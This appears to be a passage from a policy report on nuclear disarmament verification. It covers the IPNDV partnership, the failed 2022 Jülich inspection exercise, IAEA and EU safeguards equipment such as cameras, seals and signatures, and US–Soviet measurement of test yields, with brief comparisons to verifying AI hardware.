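Verification research has continued while British nuclear policy has moved away from reductions. In 2019, Britain still planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. The UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) gives a ceiling of 260 and argues that Britain cannot disarm further while Russia openly threatens it. Britain is also developing a new warhead, Astraea, which the Ministry of Defence described as progressing in October 2025 (West, 2025, *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing*). FAS's *Delays, Deferment, and Continuous at Sea Deterrence* finds that Britain has become much less open about its nuclear forces, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the government's claims about them.

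The government's draft report presents verification as one way to prepare for disarmament when conditions allow. It also records that Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States followed LETTERPRESS with a second exercise, TYPEWRITER, which they concluded in late 2024. Plant had doubted that the partners would pay for more such exercises, so this counts somewhat against his pessimism, although the draft's section on verification doesn't give TYPEWRITER's scale or results.

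AWE also does some routine verification work. UKNNL (2026), Britain's national nuclear laboratory, lists Aldermaston as one of two British laboratories accredited to analyse samples that IAEA inspectors collect. This work requires technical skill, but it supports checks on nuclear material and does not involve confirming warheads.

The minister Doughty (2026) told Parliament that the government had published its final national report in February 2026. The NPT review conference later that year ended without consensus. British Pugwash (2026) heard at a parliamentary forum in June that Britain had been prepared to support the president's final draft.

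Plant would judge Britain's intentions partly by what it builds. He wants AWE to plan for inspections when it designs new warheads and buildings, because the next warhead, Astraea, may remain in service into the last quarter of this century. AWE's verification team contributed to the design of MENSA, the new assembly and dismantlement building at Burghfield, but Anderson and colleagues describe that input as limited. For Astraea, AWE could choose containers that detectors can measure through and lay out storage areas so that inspectors can follow a warhead without seeing its design. Doing this now would be much cheaper than doing it after the warheads are in service.

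## Multinational working groups: the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification

Britain and the United States kept most of their warhead measurements secret, so other countries could learn little from them. In the second half of 2013, US State Department officials began planning an informal group in which many more governments could work on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was then finishing a two-year study that called for a worldwide body of verification experts from countries with and without nuclear weapons. According to IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* (2017), the two efforts merged, and the State Department announced the partnership in December 2014.

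Officials and technical experts from the member countries meet in working groups and report to a plenary. More than 25 countries took part in Phase I, which ran from 2015 to 2017. The Netherlands and Britain chaired the group on what monitoring should achieve, Australia and Poland chaired the group on inspections, and Sweden and the United States chaired the group on technology. Non-weapon states held four of the six chairs, a much larger role than they could have had through Norway alone.

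The groups wrote more than 50 working papers in those three years. According to a disclaimer in the Phase I report, the report gives the experts' views and commits no government to anything. This probably made agreement easier, but it also makes the agreement weak evidence of what those governments would accept in a treaty.

### Fourteen steps from missile to disposal

The main product of Phase I is a 14-step account of how a country would get rid of a warhead:

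- In steps 1 to 5, the host removes the warhead from its missile or aircraft, stores it, and takes it to the dismantlement plant.
- In steps 6 to 10, the host stores the warhead at the plant, moves it to a closed area, takes it apart, and puts the nuclear material and explosives into separate storage.
- In steps 11 to 14, the host moves the parts elsewhere, keeps them under monitoring, and finally disposes of them.

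Britain contributed to this scheme by co-chairing, with the Netherlands, the group that produced the flowchart. The partnership also built on Britain's earlier work with the United States and Norway. However, IPNDV credits the framework to the partnership as a whole.

The scheme is useful because it shows which steps inspectors won't be able to watch. For security reasons, they can't watch the host move the warhead through the plant in step 7, so they have to check its seals and identifying marks before and after. They can't watch the dismantlement in step 8 either, so they rely on checking the room, its exits and the containers that come out.

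Phase I concentrated on steps 6 to 10, which the partners considered the hardest. They assumed, realistically, that the host would present the warhead in a sealed container. They also assumed that the host would comply fully and cooperate, so the procedures only have to let an honest host demonstrate its honesty, which is much easier than detecting cheating.

In Phase II, from March 2018 to December 2019, new working groups studied declarations, reductions and technology. Phase III began in 2020, with one group taking the inspector's side and another the host's. In 2022, according to Switzerland and the United States, the partners reorganised the work around a fictional nuclear-armed state called Ipindovia. One group studied how Ipindovia could go from 500 warheads to none, and another studied how it could show that it was staying at 500. Two other groups worked on general concepts and technology.

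Verifying complete disarmament requires more certainty than verifying limits on a large arsenal. One hidden warhead adds only 0.2% to an arsenal of 500, but it would matter far more if everyone else had disarmed. Even perfect monitoring of declared warheads would not rule out hidden ones, because a cheating host could leave some out of its declaration. The partners recognised in Phase I that they would also need ways to look for undeclared warheads.

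### Other people's instruments

The partnership appears never to have built or commissioned an instrument. Its Phase I products were papers, presentations, spreadsheets and similar analysis. Switzerland and the United States mention no instrument of the partnership's own in their 2024 account of its ten years of work.

Instead, the technology group compared existing methods. It sorted them by purpose, such as detecting plutonium in a container or keeping track of a warhead, and noted the main limits of each. NTI announced in *IPNDV Phase II Concludes in Ottawa* that technology data sheets would follow the Phase II report. A catalogue like this would save negotiators a lot of work, but it cannot show whether a rival will accept a particular machine.

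The Phase I comparison also revealed serious gaps. The experts knew of no suitable way to detect explosives inside a closed container without wiping a surface for traces or damaging something. They also lacked a passive method, which measures only the radiation a material emits naturally, for determining uranium's isotopic composition or showing that a container held a minimum mass of uranium. They considered information barriers promising but said that nobody had yet developed the concepts into working systems for a range of detectors.

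The working groups said little about how two parties that distrust each other could come to trust the same instrument. The inspection group noted only that each side would need arrangements to trust that the equipment worked as it should. Britain and Norway had already spent years on this problem, and the partnership added little to their work.

NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report* lists five practical tests from Phase II. A Dutch research organisation demonstrated ways of detecting explosives, one of the gaps from Phase I. Canadian researchers demonstrated muon tomography, which uses particles from cosmic rays to look for dense material inside a container. The partners also held a tabletop exercise in Utrecht on problems common to all 14 steps. The other two tests were a measurement campaign in Belgium and a role-play inspection in Germany.

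The Belgian Nuclear Research Centre ran the campaign at Mol in 2019. Researchers tested many detectors to see how well they could confirm the presence or absence of plutonium or enriched uranium. The results influenced the choice of instruments for the second German exercise, and the centre held another campaign in 2023. These campaigns are probably the partnership's best technical work, because testing competing detectors at one site can reveal differences that are missing from the manufacturers' brochures.

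By 2024, the partners were proposing to pay more attention to options that need no radiation measurements or information barriers, according to an article for the European Leadership Network by Irmgard Niemeyer, who heads nuclear safeguards research at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany. If inspectors can get enough confidence from seals, records and searches, the two sides may never have to agree on the instrument that is hardest to trust. But those options depend even more on an unbroken chain of custody, which the partnership's own exercise had shown can easily fail.

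### An inspection that failed at Jülich

France and Germany organised two Nuclear Disarmament Verification (NuDiVe) exercises at Jülich. Forschungszentrum Jülich's notice *Nuclear Disarmament* (2019) describes a drill on a simulated warhead under conditions as realistic as possible. The Global Partnership reported that experts from 13 countries took part in the September 2019 exercise and called it a success. The exercise concentrated on procedures and used fairly simple equipment. To search for hidden material, for example, a host swept the walls and floor with a handheld detector while an inspector told them where to point it.

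The second exercise took place from 4 to 8 April 2022, with experts from 11 countries. The University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) reports that the organisers had planned for seven inspectors and seven hosts. In the scenario, the fictional state of Ipindovia had agreed to cut its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500, and the inspectors had to confirm that it dismantled one warhead without diverting any nuclear material. Some cameras and seals were already in place from earlier inspections.

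According to the University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, a small radioactive source stood in for the warhead. It contained californium-252 and barium-133, which together imitated about 50 grams of plutonium. The scenario assumed that the explosives had been removed before the exercise began, and the dismantlement itself was also imaginary.

Several institutions lent instruments and people to run them:

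| Equipment | Supplier | Task |
|---|---|---|
| TRIS, the American template system | Sandia National Laboratories | Check that the warhead was the same one as before |
| Gamma-ray camera | Japan Atomic Energy Agency | Look for radioactive material hidden in the room |
| Portal monitor | German radiation protection office | Detect material leaving the area |
| Electronic seal with an optical fibre | Dr. Neumann elektronik | Record any opening of the container |

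The portal monitor could detect 50 grams of plutonium without significant shielding. A host smuggling out 4 kg in unshielded parcels below that limit would need more than 80 trips. Shielding would let the host carry more on each trip, so inspectors cannot rely on the monitor alone.

At first the inspection went well. The inspectors checked the room, TRIS confirmed the warhead, and the hosts simulated taking it apart. They were supposed to seal the container of nuclear material immediately, before anyone moved it.

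But the hosts wrongly thought that sealing required a terminal in the equipment room, so they suggested taking the container there. The inspectors on the spot agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had searched that room for hidden material or ways out. Only one inspector accompanied the open container, along with several hosts, and one of the two cameras covering the room froze for a few minutes. The terminal for the electronic seal also failed, and the technicians brought in a spare that nobody had declared authenticated.

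After watching the recordings, the inspectors could not rule out that a host leaning over the container had taken something out. They also realised that nobody had checked the cart under the container. On the last day, they told the hosts that they could not confirm the dismantlement. The hosts were confident that no material could have gone missing and wanted the imaginary treaty's commission to investigate the incident.

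The inspectors took another radiation measurement with TRIS after the container was sealed, but only to record a new template for later comparisons. If somebody had already removed part of the plutonium, the new template would have recorded only what was left.

Both teams also made a mistake that could have harmed the host. The inspectors handed over their own storage device, and the host connected it to a terminal that both sides relied on. In a real inspection, the device might have carried software to alter the terminal. Britain's weapons engineers can spend months looking for a hidden switch, but plugging in an unknown device for convenience can undo that work.

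The failure reflects poor preparation more than problems with the detectors. Covid had prevented the teams from meeting in person beforehand, and several participants were new to verification. Their short checklist and much longer procedures gave different limits on how many people could enter the area. The rooms were hot and crowded, and the evaluators said the inspectors' protective suits made it harder to communicate. The host team used WhatsApp instead of the radios provided and later admitted this had made its communication less open.

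A well-trained team would probably have sealed the container in the right room. But this team was friendly and had detailed instructions, and a real cheat could make the same suggestion about moving the container. The inspectors were right to withhold approval, even though it seems nobody had diverted anything. Their decision is also more convincing than another success would have been, because the evaluators thought the organisers looked disappointed by it.

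NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* gave outsiders a more positive account of the two exercises. It reports on a meeting at the 2022 NPT review conference and presents the exercises as showing that states with and without nuclear weapons can create a credible process together. It quotes no inspector on the failure to confirm dismantlement that April. To their credit, the organisers published the failure and its causes in full.

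### A conclusion older than most of its tests

The partnership's central judgement, which its experts reached in November 2017, is that existing technologies, information barriers and procedures "should make possible multilaterally monitored nuclear warhead dismantlement" without revealing secrets. The experts based this on their working papers, briefings about earlier national projects, and a one-day exercise in which they talked through the procedures. The Belgian measurements and the exercises in Germany came later.

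At the end of Phase II, the partners said their practical tests had reinforced the judgement, though they added that each country would need its own arrangements. They repeated it in Phase III. The later work does support parts of the judgement, but very unevenly:

| What has to work | What the partners tried | What is still weak |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the warhead and its parts | Two role-play inspections at Jülich | The inspectors could not rule out diversion in 2022 |
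| Detecting nuclear material in a container | Measurements in Belgium and a demonstration in Canada | Uranium is much harder to confirm than plutonium |
| Detecting explosives in a container | A demonstration in the Netherlands | Phase I found no suitable method for closed containers |
| Protecting secrets during measurement | TRIS at Jülich in 2022 | The surrogate held no secrets to leak |
| Tracking warheads in transport and long-term storage | A tabletop exercise in Brussels | Participants discussed the procedures instead of carrying them out |
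| Resolving a disputed inspection | Working-group discussion | The 2022 dispute ended without a ruling |

The Brussels exercise in June 2022 brought together more than 50 people from 19 countries, according to NTI. Tabletop exercises are good for finding steps missing from a written procedure, but less good for finding equipment failures such as a frozen camera.

The partners accept that no single check can give certainty, but they argue that many checks over a long time can build confidence. This is reasonable if the checks fail independently. Suppose a host diverts some plutonium and each of five independent checks has a 30% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one detects it is 83%. If one mistake can disable all five, the chance may be little better than 30%. At Jülich, moving the container put it in an unsearched room with one inspector and poor camera coverage, so several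 safeguards weakened at once.

The judgement is therefore plausible for a cooperative host with plutonium weapons and well-trained teams. The partnership has produced very little evidence about hosts that try to cheat, because none of its published exercises, unlike the American field test of 1967, set out to measure how often inspectors detect cheating.

### Russia and China as observers

The Phase I report lists Russia and China as observers, which meant they could hear the discussions but were not full partners. Hiroshima for Peace records that neither country joined Phase II, and their reasons for leaving are unclear.

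Russia and China continued to discuss disarmament verification in a UN group of experts from 25 countries, which first met in May 2018 and adopted a report by consensus the following year. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but are outside the NPT, also belonged to the group. Russia and China may have preferred a forum that the United States did not lead and where they could block wording they disliked.

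Russia has since made a broader objection. In a submission to the UN, it pointed out that a later group of governmental experts never agreed on whether it was useful to develop verification technology in advance for future negotiators. The experts also didn't agree on the need for international training efforts or a permanent technical group. Russia took this as a sign that the basic concepts were not ready.

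This argument has some merit, though a government that dislikes inspections would also find it convenient. Norway and the United Kingdom had a similar worry about equipment designed before a treaty, but still wanted to begin early. If everyone waits for a treaty, the negotiators may have nothing they can use to verify it.

Russia and China's absence from the partnership matters more now than in 2018. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a US official told a disarmament conference in Geneva that month that China might match the American arsenal within four or five years. China has resisted limits on its forces. Any major new agreement would probably need Russia or China, and neither has helped shape the partnership's procedures.

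They can still read many of its papers, which are public, but that is no substitute for raising objections during design. Friendly countries could make the same mistake with AI verification hardware if they spend ten years agreeing on a device among themselves, then find that China objects to one of its components.

### After Phase III

The partners planned to finish Phase III in 2025 and hoped to start a fourth phase in early 2026. It is unclear whether they did, or how much support the US government still gives. The partnership would be hard to run without that support, because the State Department has led the work with NTI from the start and an American laboratory supplied the template system at Jülich.

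In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) by 164 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. Its sponsors, Brazil and Norway, explain that it asked governments for their written views and arranged three informal meetings. It did not yet create the group named in its title.

A second resolution, in 2025, did establish the group, by 170 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The resolution's text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The UN Secretary-General will choose 21 experts from governments' nominations to serve in a personal capacity. They will hold four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029.

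The group could study topics ranging from the removal of deployed warheads to checking that a country that says it has disarmed has no undeclared nuclear material. It could also study missiles and other means of delivery. The experts are to assess what earlier projects learned and preserve that knowledge within the UN, which could be valuable if IPNDV becomes inactive. Eight weeks of meetings should be enough to compare existing exercises, but not to run many new ones. The group's mandate under the resolution does not include building equipment.

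The resolution invites the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) to give the group technical help. UNIDIR has also been working with a separate expert panel. Its *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) announced that the panel would present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026.

Russian and Chinese experts could join the new group if their governments nominate them and the Secretary-General selects them. The group will seek consensus, but if it can't reach one, each expert may include a separate view in the report. A Russian engineer could use that view to explain why a particular seal or detector is unacceptable, which would give designers a specific problem to fix.

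## Equipment in daily use: the IAEA and the EU's Joint Research Centre

Borrowing an instrument for a week gives a poor indication of whether it will last for years in someone else's building. The IAEA has much more experience with long-term use. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals in 2025. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the availability of its cameras, electronic seals and radiation monitors above 99.9% for the year to June 2025, meaning fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses. By comparison, a camera froze and a seal terminal failed within five days at Jülich.

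The IAEA counts its own failures, and the figure covers only whether the equipment ran, which is different from whether anybody fooled it.

### From a stated need to an authorised instrument

The IAEA relies on governments to develop much of this equipment, and it starts by publishing what it needs. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2022) set out capabilities that the agency's regular budget does not fund. An update (IAEA, 2024) identified the most pressing ones for 2024 and 2025, including new sealing systems.

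Governments respond through "support programmes", which can supply money, engineers, finished equipment or access to a nuclear plant for testing. In the year to June 2025, 23 states and the European Commission contributed to 281 tasks. The UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021-2024* ties Britain's contribution to the IAEA's published needs and offers free consultants.

According to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a task begins when IAEA staff write a proposal and a government accepts it. Each side names one person to run the work. They agree on a plan and meet to review progress. When the task ends, the IAEA's officer records the result and how the agency is using it.

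Before inspectors rely on an instrument, someone has to try to defeat it, and that should be someone other than the developer, who has probably already guarded against every attack they could think of. For example, when American and Finnish programmes were working on a radio tag for tracking items such as fuel casks, the IAEA's own experts took on the preliminary vulnerability review.

The IAEA's plans for a radar sensor show how these steps follow one another. The agency wanted to know whether radar could detect someone reaching into a cabinet or small room more cheaply than lasers. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States offered to run experiments with the agency. If these went well and the sensor passed a vulnerability review, Brookhaven would build a test system and the IAEA would then build its own version.

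Field trials come next, sometimes with competing products. When the IAEA was moving from analogue video to digital cameras, it field-tested a French, an American and a German system, according to a report at the time in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

The last step is formal authorisation, which can be limited to particular uses or sites. In 2021 the IAEA authorised a new program for reviewing camera images, but for use only at its headquarters. Before inspectors could use it on portable computers at nuclear sites, it needed more tests, which the agency expected to finish in the third quarter of 2022. The agency has since authorised software that recognises objects in surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, and validated it for one in Japan.

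At the end of June 2025, the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 items of equipment, which had cost more than €259 million. That is an average of about €4,700 each, though the items range from office computers to measuring systems for whole plants. The regular budget did not cover €69.1 million of the department's work for 2022–23, up from €45.7 million for 2018–19.

The gap alone is roughly €35 million a year, at least ten times what Britain spends on warhead verification research, although it also covers training, laboratory work and computing. The figure leaves out much of what governments contribute directly, such as research and access to their plants, so the full cost of developing one instrument is hard to work out. Equipment also wears out, and the IAEA expects that from the late 2020s replacements will cost more than it has historically received for them.

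### A camera, its cable and its memory card

By mid-2025 the IAEA had almost finished replacing its older cameras with its current model, the Next Generation Surveillance System. Germany's support programme fixes software faults in the system and adapts it to new needs. Researchers on an American task studied how radiation affects the system. Neutrons can damage the memory cards that store the pictures, so the researchers designed a shield. Support programmes were due to make about 250 of these shields in early 2022.

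Some older analogue cameras remain useful, but each sends its pictures down a cable to a separate recording module. A cheat could splice a recording of an undisturbed room into that cable. The new module therefore checks the cable by sending a faint electrical signal down it and measuring the echoes. A splice reflects some of the signal, and the delay $t$ gives the distance to it:

$$d = \frac{vt}{2}$$

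The 2 is there because the signal travels out and back. If signals move through the cable at a speed $v$ of 200,000 km a second, an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from a point 20 metres away.

An assessment under the American support programme looked for weaknesses in this feature and finished in 2020. The IAEA then planned to add tools to its review software so that inspectors could routinely examine the cable readings, but did not expect them until mid-2023. So even with a good process, about three years can pass between a test and the resulting change to a system already in service.

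Inspectors also have far too many surveillance images to look through. To train software that picks out important objects, people first have to label a large number of old images by hand. They have to do this at the IAEA's headquarters because the images are confidential, even though most show civil plants.

By early 2022 the IAEA was working on requirements for its next camera, which it intends to introduce after 2028. That allows at least six years to develop a device whose basic job, taking pictures of a room, will hardly change. AI chips go through several generations in six years, so a verification device developed at this pace could be out of date before anyone installed it.

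### A bolt that inspectors read with sound

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has supported the IAEA since 1981. One of its most durable products is a seal that replaces one of the ordinary bolts holding down the lid of a container of spent reactor fuel. Each seal contains a random pattern that uniquely identifies it and a separate element that shows whether anyone has removed it. Inspectors read the seal with ultrasound, which works under several metres of water.

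The centre began developing this type of bolt in 1985. Dickinson, Toornvliet and colleagues (1987), in *JRC ISPRA Sealing-bolts for Containers*, reported the first field tests at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. Two of them worked for British Nuclear Fuels, which ran the site, so the operator was involved in the trials from the start. It also controlled the timetable. The developers had made modified bolts for a second exercise in June 1987, but at the last moment the company asked them to postpone because it wanted to clean the area around the pond.

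The trials became much more thorough between 1990 and 1992. D'Agraives reports in *Ultrasonic sealing techniques* that the centre held 11 exercises at Sellafield and three at its laboratory in Ispra, Italy, with Euratom and IAEA inspectors present. By then the bolt had been in development for about seven years, roughly as long as Britain and Norway took to get from their first meetings to tests on reference samples, but the bolt went on to be used.

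Euratom uses ultrasonic bolt seals in the storage ponds at La Hague, a French plant that reprocesses spent fuel. *Developments in the Deployment of Ultrasonic Bolt Seals at the Storage Ponds* (2014) explains why. Inspectors check ordinary spent fuel by the faint blue light it gives off in water, but for other types they have to lower a neutron and gamma detector into the pond, which takes a lot of work. Once they have measured and sealed such an item, they can check the seal on later visits instead of measuring the item again.

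The bolt has also been demonstrated outside Europe. *Ultrasonic sealing system developed for Atucha 1 & 2 spent fuel underwater storage ponds in Argentina* (Bonino and Littmann, 2017) describes the demonstration, which the European Commission paid for. The centre worked on it with ABACC, the agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear material.

The Joint Research Centre runs a two-day course that teaches new inspectors to install and read its seals, and to guide a plant operator who may have to do part of the work. The inspected party may therefore handle a seal while the inspector watches. This is a concern because both teams lost sight of a bag of seals at AWE.

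A doubtful seal is less serious on safeguarded fuel than on a warhead container. If one check in 1,000 wrongly suggested tampering, 24,000 checks a year would produce 24 false alarms. Each would be a nuisance, but inspectors could measure the fuel again and look at all the data, whereas a host could not simply invite them to open a warhead container.

### Watching a whole room with a laser

Sealing casks one by one takes time, and inspectors may have to climb on top of the casks or work near strong radiation. The IAEA and the Joint Research Centre therefore developed a laser curtain, which sweeps a beam across the storage area and records anything that crosses it. Inspectors need to review only these events instead of months of pictures.

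By January 2022 the IAEA had provisionally authorised the curtain and installed one at Atucha, and was testing others in Belgium and Germany. By the end of 2024 it had curtains at five facilities in four states. With the Commission's support, it is now redesigning the hardware and software for a third version.

These are the paths that four instruments took:

| Instrument | Development and testing | Use |
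|---|---|---|
| Current surveillance camera | German programme maintains it; American tasks studied weaknesses and radiation damage | Almost all older cameras replaced by mid-2025 |
| Ultrasonic bolt | Joint Research Centre developed it; 11 exercises at Sellafield in 1990–92 | Ponds at La Hague; demonstration in Argentina |
| Laser curtain | IAEA and Joint Research Centre developed it; trials in Belgium and Germany | Five facilities in four states by the end of 2024 |
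| Robot for checking spent fuel in ponds | Australian programme improved its software; Swedish and Finnish programmes supported the tests | Authorised by mid-2025 and used at several facilities |

All four had outside help after the first prototype, but the UK–Norway information barrier had little. A government that develops an instrument for the IAEA can hand it to an organisation that will install it, repair it and ask for a better one.

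### One camera, two inspectorates

EU countries accept inspections from Euratom as well as the IAEA (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024), so a plant could end up with two cameras watching the same door. The obvious solution is joint-use equipment, where both inspectorates use one camera but draw their own conclusions.

The IAEA and Euratom took a long time to reach this arrangement. Euratom had been inspecting its members since 1960, and in the negotiations over the NPT's safeguards those members saw little reason to be inspected twice. But the IAEA could not simply rely on a group of states to verify itself. Under the agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA takes account of Euratom's work but still makes independent measurements. Much of the work was still duplicated, and in 1992 the two inspectorates agreed to share more equipment and divide up more of the work.

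For sharing to be safe, neither should have to trust the other with the pictures. A digital signature can provide this. The camera holds a secret number, its private key, and both inspectorates have a matching public key. In RSA, a widely used method, the camera reduces each picture to a short number $h$ and uses the private key $d$ to compute a signature $s$. Anyone with the public numbers $e$ and $n$ can check it:

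$$s = h^{d} \bmod n, \qquad s^{e} \bmod n = h$$

Here "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. Take $n = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, which are far too small for real use. If a picture reduces to 5, its signature is 14, because $5^7$ is 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14. An inspector checks the signature by calculating $14^3 = 2{,}744$, which leaves a remainder of 5. If somebody changes the picture so that it reduces to 6, the check fails. Working out $d$ from the public numbers is easy when $n$ is 33, but infeasible with today's computers when $n$ has hundreds of digits.

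The IAEA uses public keys with its cameras. If the camera and the inspectorates all shared one secret key instead, anyone able to check a picture could also forge one. The IAEA has also begun replacing its older electronic seal with an "asymmetric" one, which presumably means that the new seal uses public keys too. By mid-2025 it had deployed the new seal in eight facilities in four states.

Signatures also help the host. They protect data from changes without encryption, so a plant operator could read everything that leaves the building but not alter it. In civil plants, this largely resolves the conflict between the inspector's fear of false data and the host's fear of hidden messages. It does not help with warheads, because the data are secret.

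A signature also proves only that nobody has changed the picture since the camera signed it. Someone could still hold a photograph in front of the lens, and whoever loaded the private key might have kept a copy.

The IAEA is supposed to verify the reports of national and regional safeguards authorities, but these authorities have themselves provided cameras, other hardware and data-analysis software for joint-use systems. The Joint Research Centre is in a similarly awkward position, since it belongs to the same European Commission as Euratom's inspectors. *EU Contributions to Safeguards* (2022), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls the centre's support crucial to Euratom's ability to draw its annual conclusions.

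The IAEA protects its independence partly by deciding on each tool itself. After the Joint Research Centre developed a program that summarises long recordings, the IAEA assessed it and sent the centre a draft report in April 2021. The IAEA, the centre and Euratom then discussed how to build the program into the IAEA's own review software, which the IAEA would do only if it proved realistic. However, the IAEA and the Commission have also developed some data-analysis software together, which the IAEA authorised for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025. An error in shared software could mislead both inspectorates at once.

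When two inspectorates share an instrument, their separate conclusions therefore provide less assurance than they seem to. Suppose a camera has a 5% chance of missing a diversion, and each inspectorate independently has a 10% chance of overlooking one that the camera recorded. With one shared camera, the chance that both inspectorates miss the diversion is about 6%. With separate cameras that fail independently, it is about 2%. At an ordinary European power plant, the money saved by sharing probably justifies the added risk. Two rivals would want to calculate this risk before agreeing to share a device.

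### Why these instruments left the laboratory

Several conditions helped the IAEA's equipment, and almost none of them applied to warhead instruments. A treaty is in force, and 191 states had safeguards agreements with the IAEA in mid-2025. Inspectors need equipment every year, whether or not ministers take an interest. The agency has a regular budget, although governments add to it and sometimes argue about the cost. For instance, it has been installing new equipment at Canadian reactors while still discussing with Canada how to pay for the rest.

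A permanent customer like the IAEA also gets involved before a building is finished. Finland is completing a facility to pack spent fuel for burial, and the IAEA has been working out inspection arrangements with the European Commission, the Finnish regulator and the operators. By 2025 the IAEA had a first prototype of a system that would analyse the facility's data almost immediately. Plant wanted AWE to plan for inspections in the same way when it designs warheads and buildings.

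The other big difference is that spent fuel is much less secret than a warhead. It is hard to tell how much secrecy matters by itself, because equipment for verifying warheads also lacked the treaty, the budget and the customer. The Trilateral Initiative, the IAEA's work with the United States and Russia on weapon material, never reached routine use either, but it also had no agreement in force.

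Uranium enrichment is a better comparison. It falls under the same safeguards system as spent fuel, but the centrifuges are closely guarded because their design would help someone make weapons material. In 2022 the IAEA was still looking for unintrusive ways to monitor the flow of uranium gas through the centrifuges and to detect highly enriched uranium as soon as a plant produced any.

The IAEA has made more progress outside the secret part of the plant. The United States has given it a system that automatically measures uranium in the cylinders that enter and leave, so it does not involve the centrifuges. This suggests that secrecy slows development even when the other conditions are met, though gas flow may also be harder to measure than uranium in a cylinder. Checking what enters and leaves is also the IPNDV's strategy for dismantlement.

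### A host that did not design the device as an equal

The IAEA's record is strong evidence that sceptical inspectors and nervous operators can accept the same equipment for decades, but much weaker evidence that rivals can design equipment together. Most inspected states accepted IAEA instruments because a treaty obliged them to accept inspections. They could raise concerns about safety or confidentiality, and some helped to test the equipment, but they did not approve every component, as each side would in a two-party project.

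Rivals contribute to the same system. The United States, Russia and China all have support programmes, and laboratories in all three analyse samples for the IAEA. American and Russian experts, along with others, also worked on a more sensitive subject. They helped the agency define a model of a secret nuclear facility, so that it could estimate how long a state would need to build one. But each government was helping a third party that would make the final decision, which is easier than persuading a rival to accept hardware built by the other side. An AI agreement might have no such third party.

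Nuclear-weapon states also allow IAEA monitoring when the material is not secret. At the United States' request, the agency has been preparing to monitor American plutonium on its way to permanent burial, and has installed more cameras and measuring equipment at the site that will ship it. That plutonium was already under IAEA safeguards, which the United States accepts voluntarily.

In Ukraine, the IAEA's cameras, seals and remote monitors have helped it keep track of nuclear material at plants that inspectors had trouble reaching during the war. In Iran, the equipment could not make up for the government's refusal to cooperate. Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), a CNN report, describes how the agency asked the UN that September to hold Iran accountable for failing to keep to its safeguards. Iran might have found it harder to object to a jointly designed camera,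 but it could have switched that camera off just as easily.

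## Projects between adversaries

Rival governments can all help the IAEA because the agency decides which equipment to use. Two rivals working directly with each other have no third party to make that decision. The United States has nonetheless worked on verification with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, under several arrangements. In 1988 each side took its own instruments to the other's territory. At about the same time, the Soviet Union let the Americans install a machine built in the United States. Later the two countries agreed on the design of an instrument, but the inspections it was meant for had been abandoned by the time it worked.

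### Two explosions, measured by both sides

In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified it until 1990, though both said they were keeping to the limit. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

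The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves that it recorded abroad. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) gives the official uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Even with that uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in 40 of appearing to comply with the 150-kiloton legal limit, and the chance that two such tests would both appear to comply would be one in 1,600.

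The second figure assumes independent errors, but much of the uncertainty came from the rock, which affects every test at a site in the same way. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan looks bigger. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give an American example from 1965, when an 80-kiloton test in Alaska came out at 300 kilotons under the Nevada formula. An analyst who corrected too little for the rock would see Soviet violations that had not happened.

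The Reagan administration wanted to measure the shock wave on site instead, with a system called CORRTEX. Inspectors lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses reflect from the crushed end, so their echoes show how far the wave has travelled. (The IAEA's newer cameras check their cables for tampering in a similar way.) In the first moments, and in uniform rock, the radius $R$ of the shock wave at time $t$ depends on the yield $W$ and the density of the rock $\rho$:

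$$R^5 \propto \frac{W t^2}{\rho}$$

Because the radius is raised to the fifth power, a radius that is 3% too large gives a yield about 16% too large. Inspectors therefore need to know exactly where the cable lies relative to the bomb and what the rock is like, and they depend on the host for both. Lamb calls the method more intrusive than seismic monitoring and rejects the claim made in Congress that it was free of systematic error.

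Measuring the shock wave had a great advantage over analysing the radioactive debris, because the shock wave reveals mainly the explosion's yield, while the debris may also reveal how the weapon was designed. The two governments could therefore let each other measure the shock wave without an information barrier.

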